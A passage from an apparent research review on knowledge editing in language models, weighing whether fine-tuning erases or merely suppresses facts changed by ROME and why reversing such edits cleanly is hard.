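Microsoft did not return to the top three at any listed stage. Cheng and colleagues give a similar example, in which an edit changed where the engraver Laurent Cars worked from Paris to Philadelphia, and fine-tuning then changed it to London. But in another of their examples, an edit moved an Indian television programme to Poland, and fine-tuning returned it to India. They do not count how often each outcome occurs.

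Wen and Zhang conclude that ROME is good at erasing old knowledge. Their result is the main evidence against the suppression account, but their set-up may have made the old answers less likely to return. To avoid teaching the model the facts again, they removed all training text that contained the true answers, so the word "Microsoft" never appeared in the fine-tuning data. However, they also removed text that contained the answers to the unedited facts, and those facts survived fine-tuning, so the filtering is unlikely to explain the whole result.

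A better explanation may be that fine-tuning weakens the edit without removing it, and a weakened edit can produce a third answer. For example, the hidden state for "Microsoft" might be at 0 on a line and the edited state for "Apple" at 10, with states near 5 leading to "Intel". Fine-tuning that halves the edit's effect would then make the model answer "Intel", even if everything that once supported "Microsoft" were still in the network.

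This would also help reconcile the fine-tuning results with those from the mask and the prefix. Holmov and Baser and their colleagues trained the mask and the prefix to favour the old answers, which is not the purpose of ordinary fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues' retraining experiment fits this pattern, because training on some of the true answers brought back others. How much came back depended strongly on which layers they had edited, so the difference between erasure and suppression may be a matter of degree.

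### Why a fragile edit can resist clean removal

An edit can be easy to break and leave the old fact recoverable, yet still be hard to remove cleanly, because breaking an edit takes much less precision than reversing it. A direct edit works only if the prompt produces roughly the right key and the later layers respond to the new value as they did when the editor calculated it. Unusual tokens, a prefix or further training can disrupt either condition without subtracting the update from the weights.

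*Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* distinguishes removing an edit's influence from restoring the original behaviour. As with counter-edits, many internal states can produce the old answer, so weakening the edit enough may bring that answer back. A complete reversal would have to correct thousands of internal values without disturbing any others.

The mask and the prefix are much less exact than that, and they often raised perplexity on ordinary text while restoring old answers. Fine-tuning can remove an edit without restoring the old answer, and it also changes the rest of the model.
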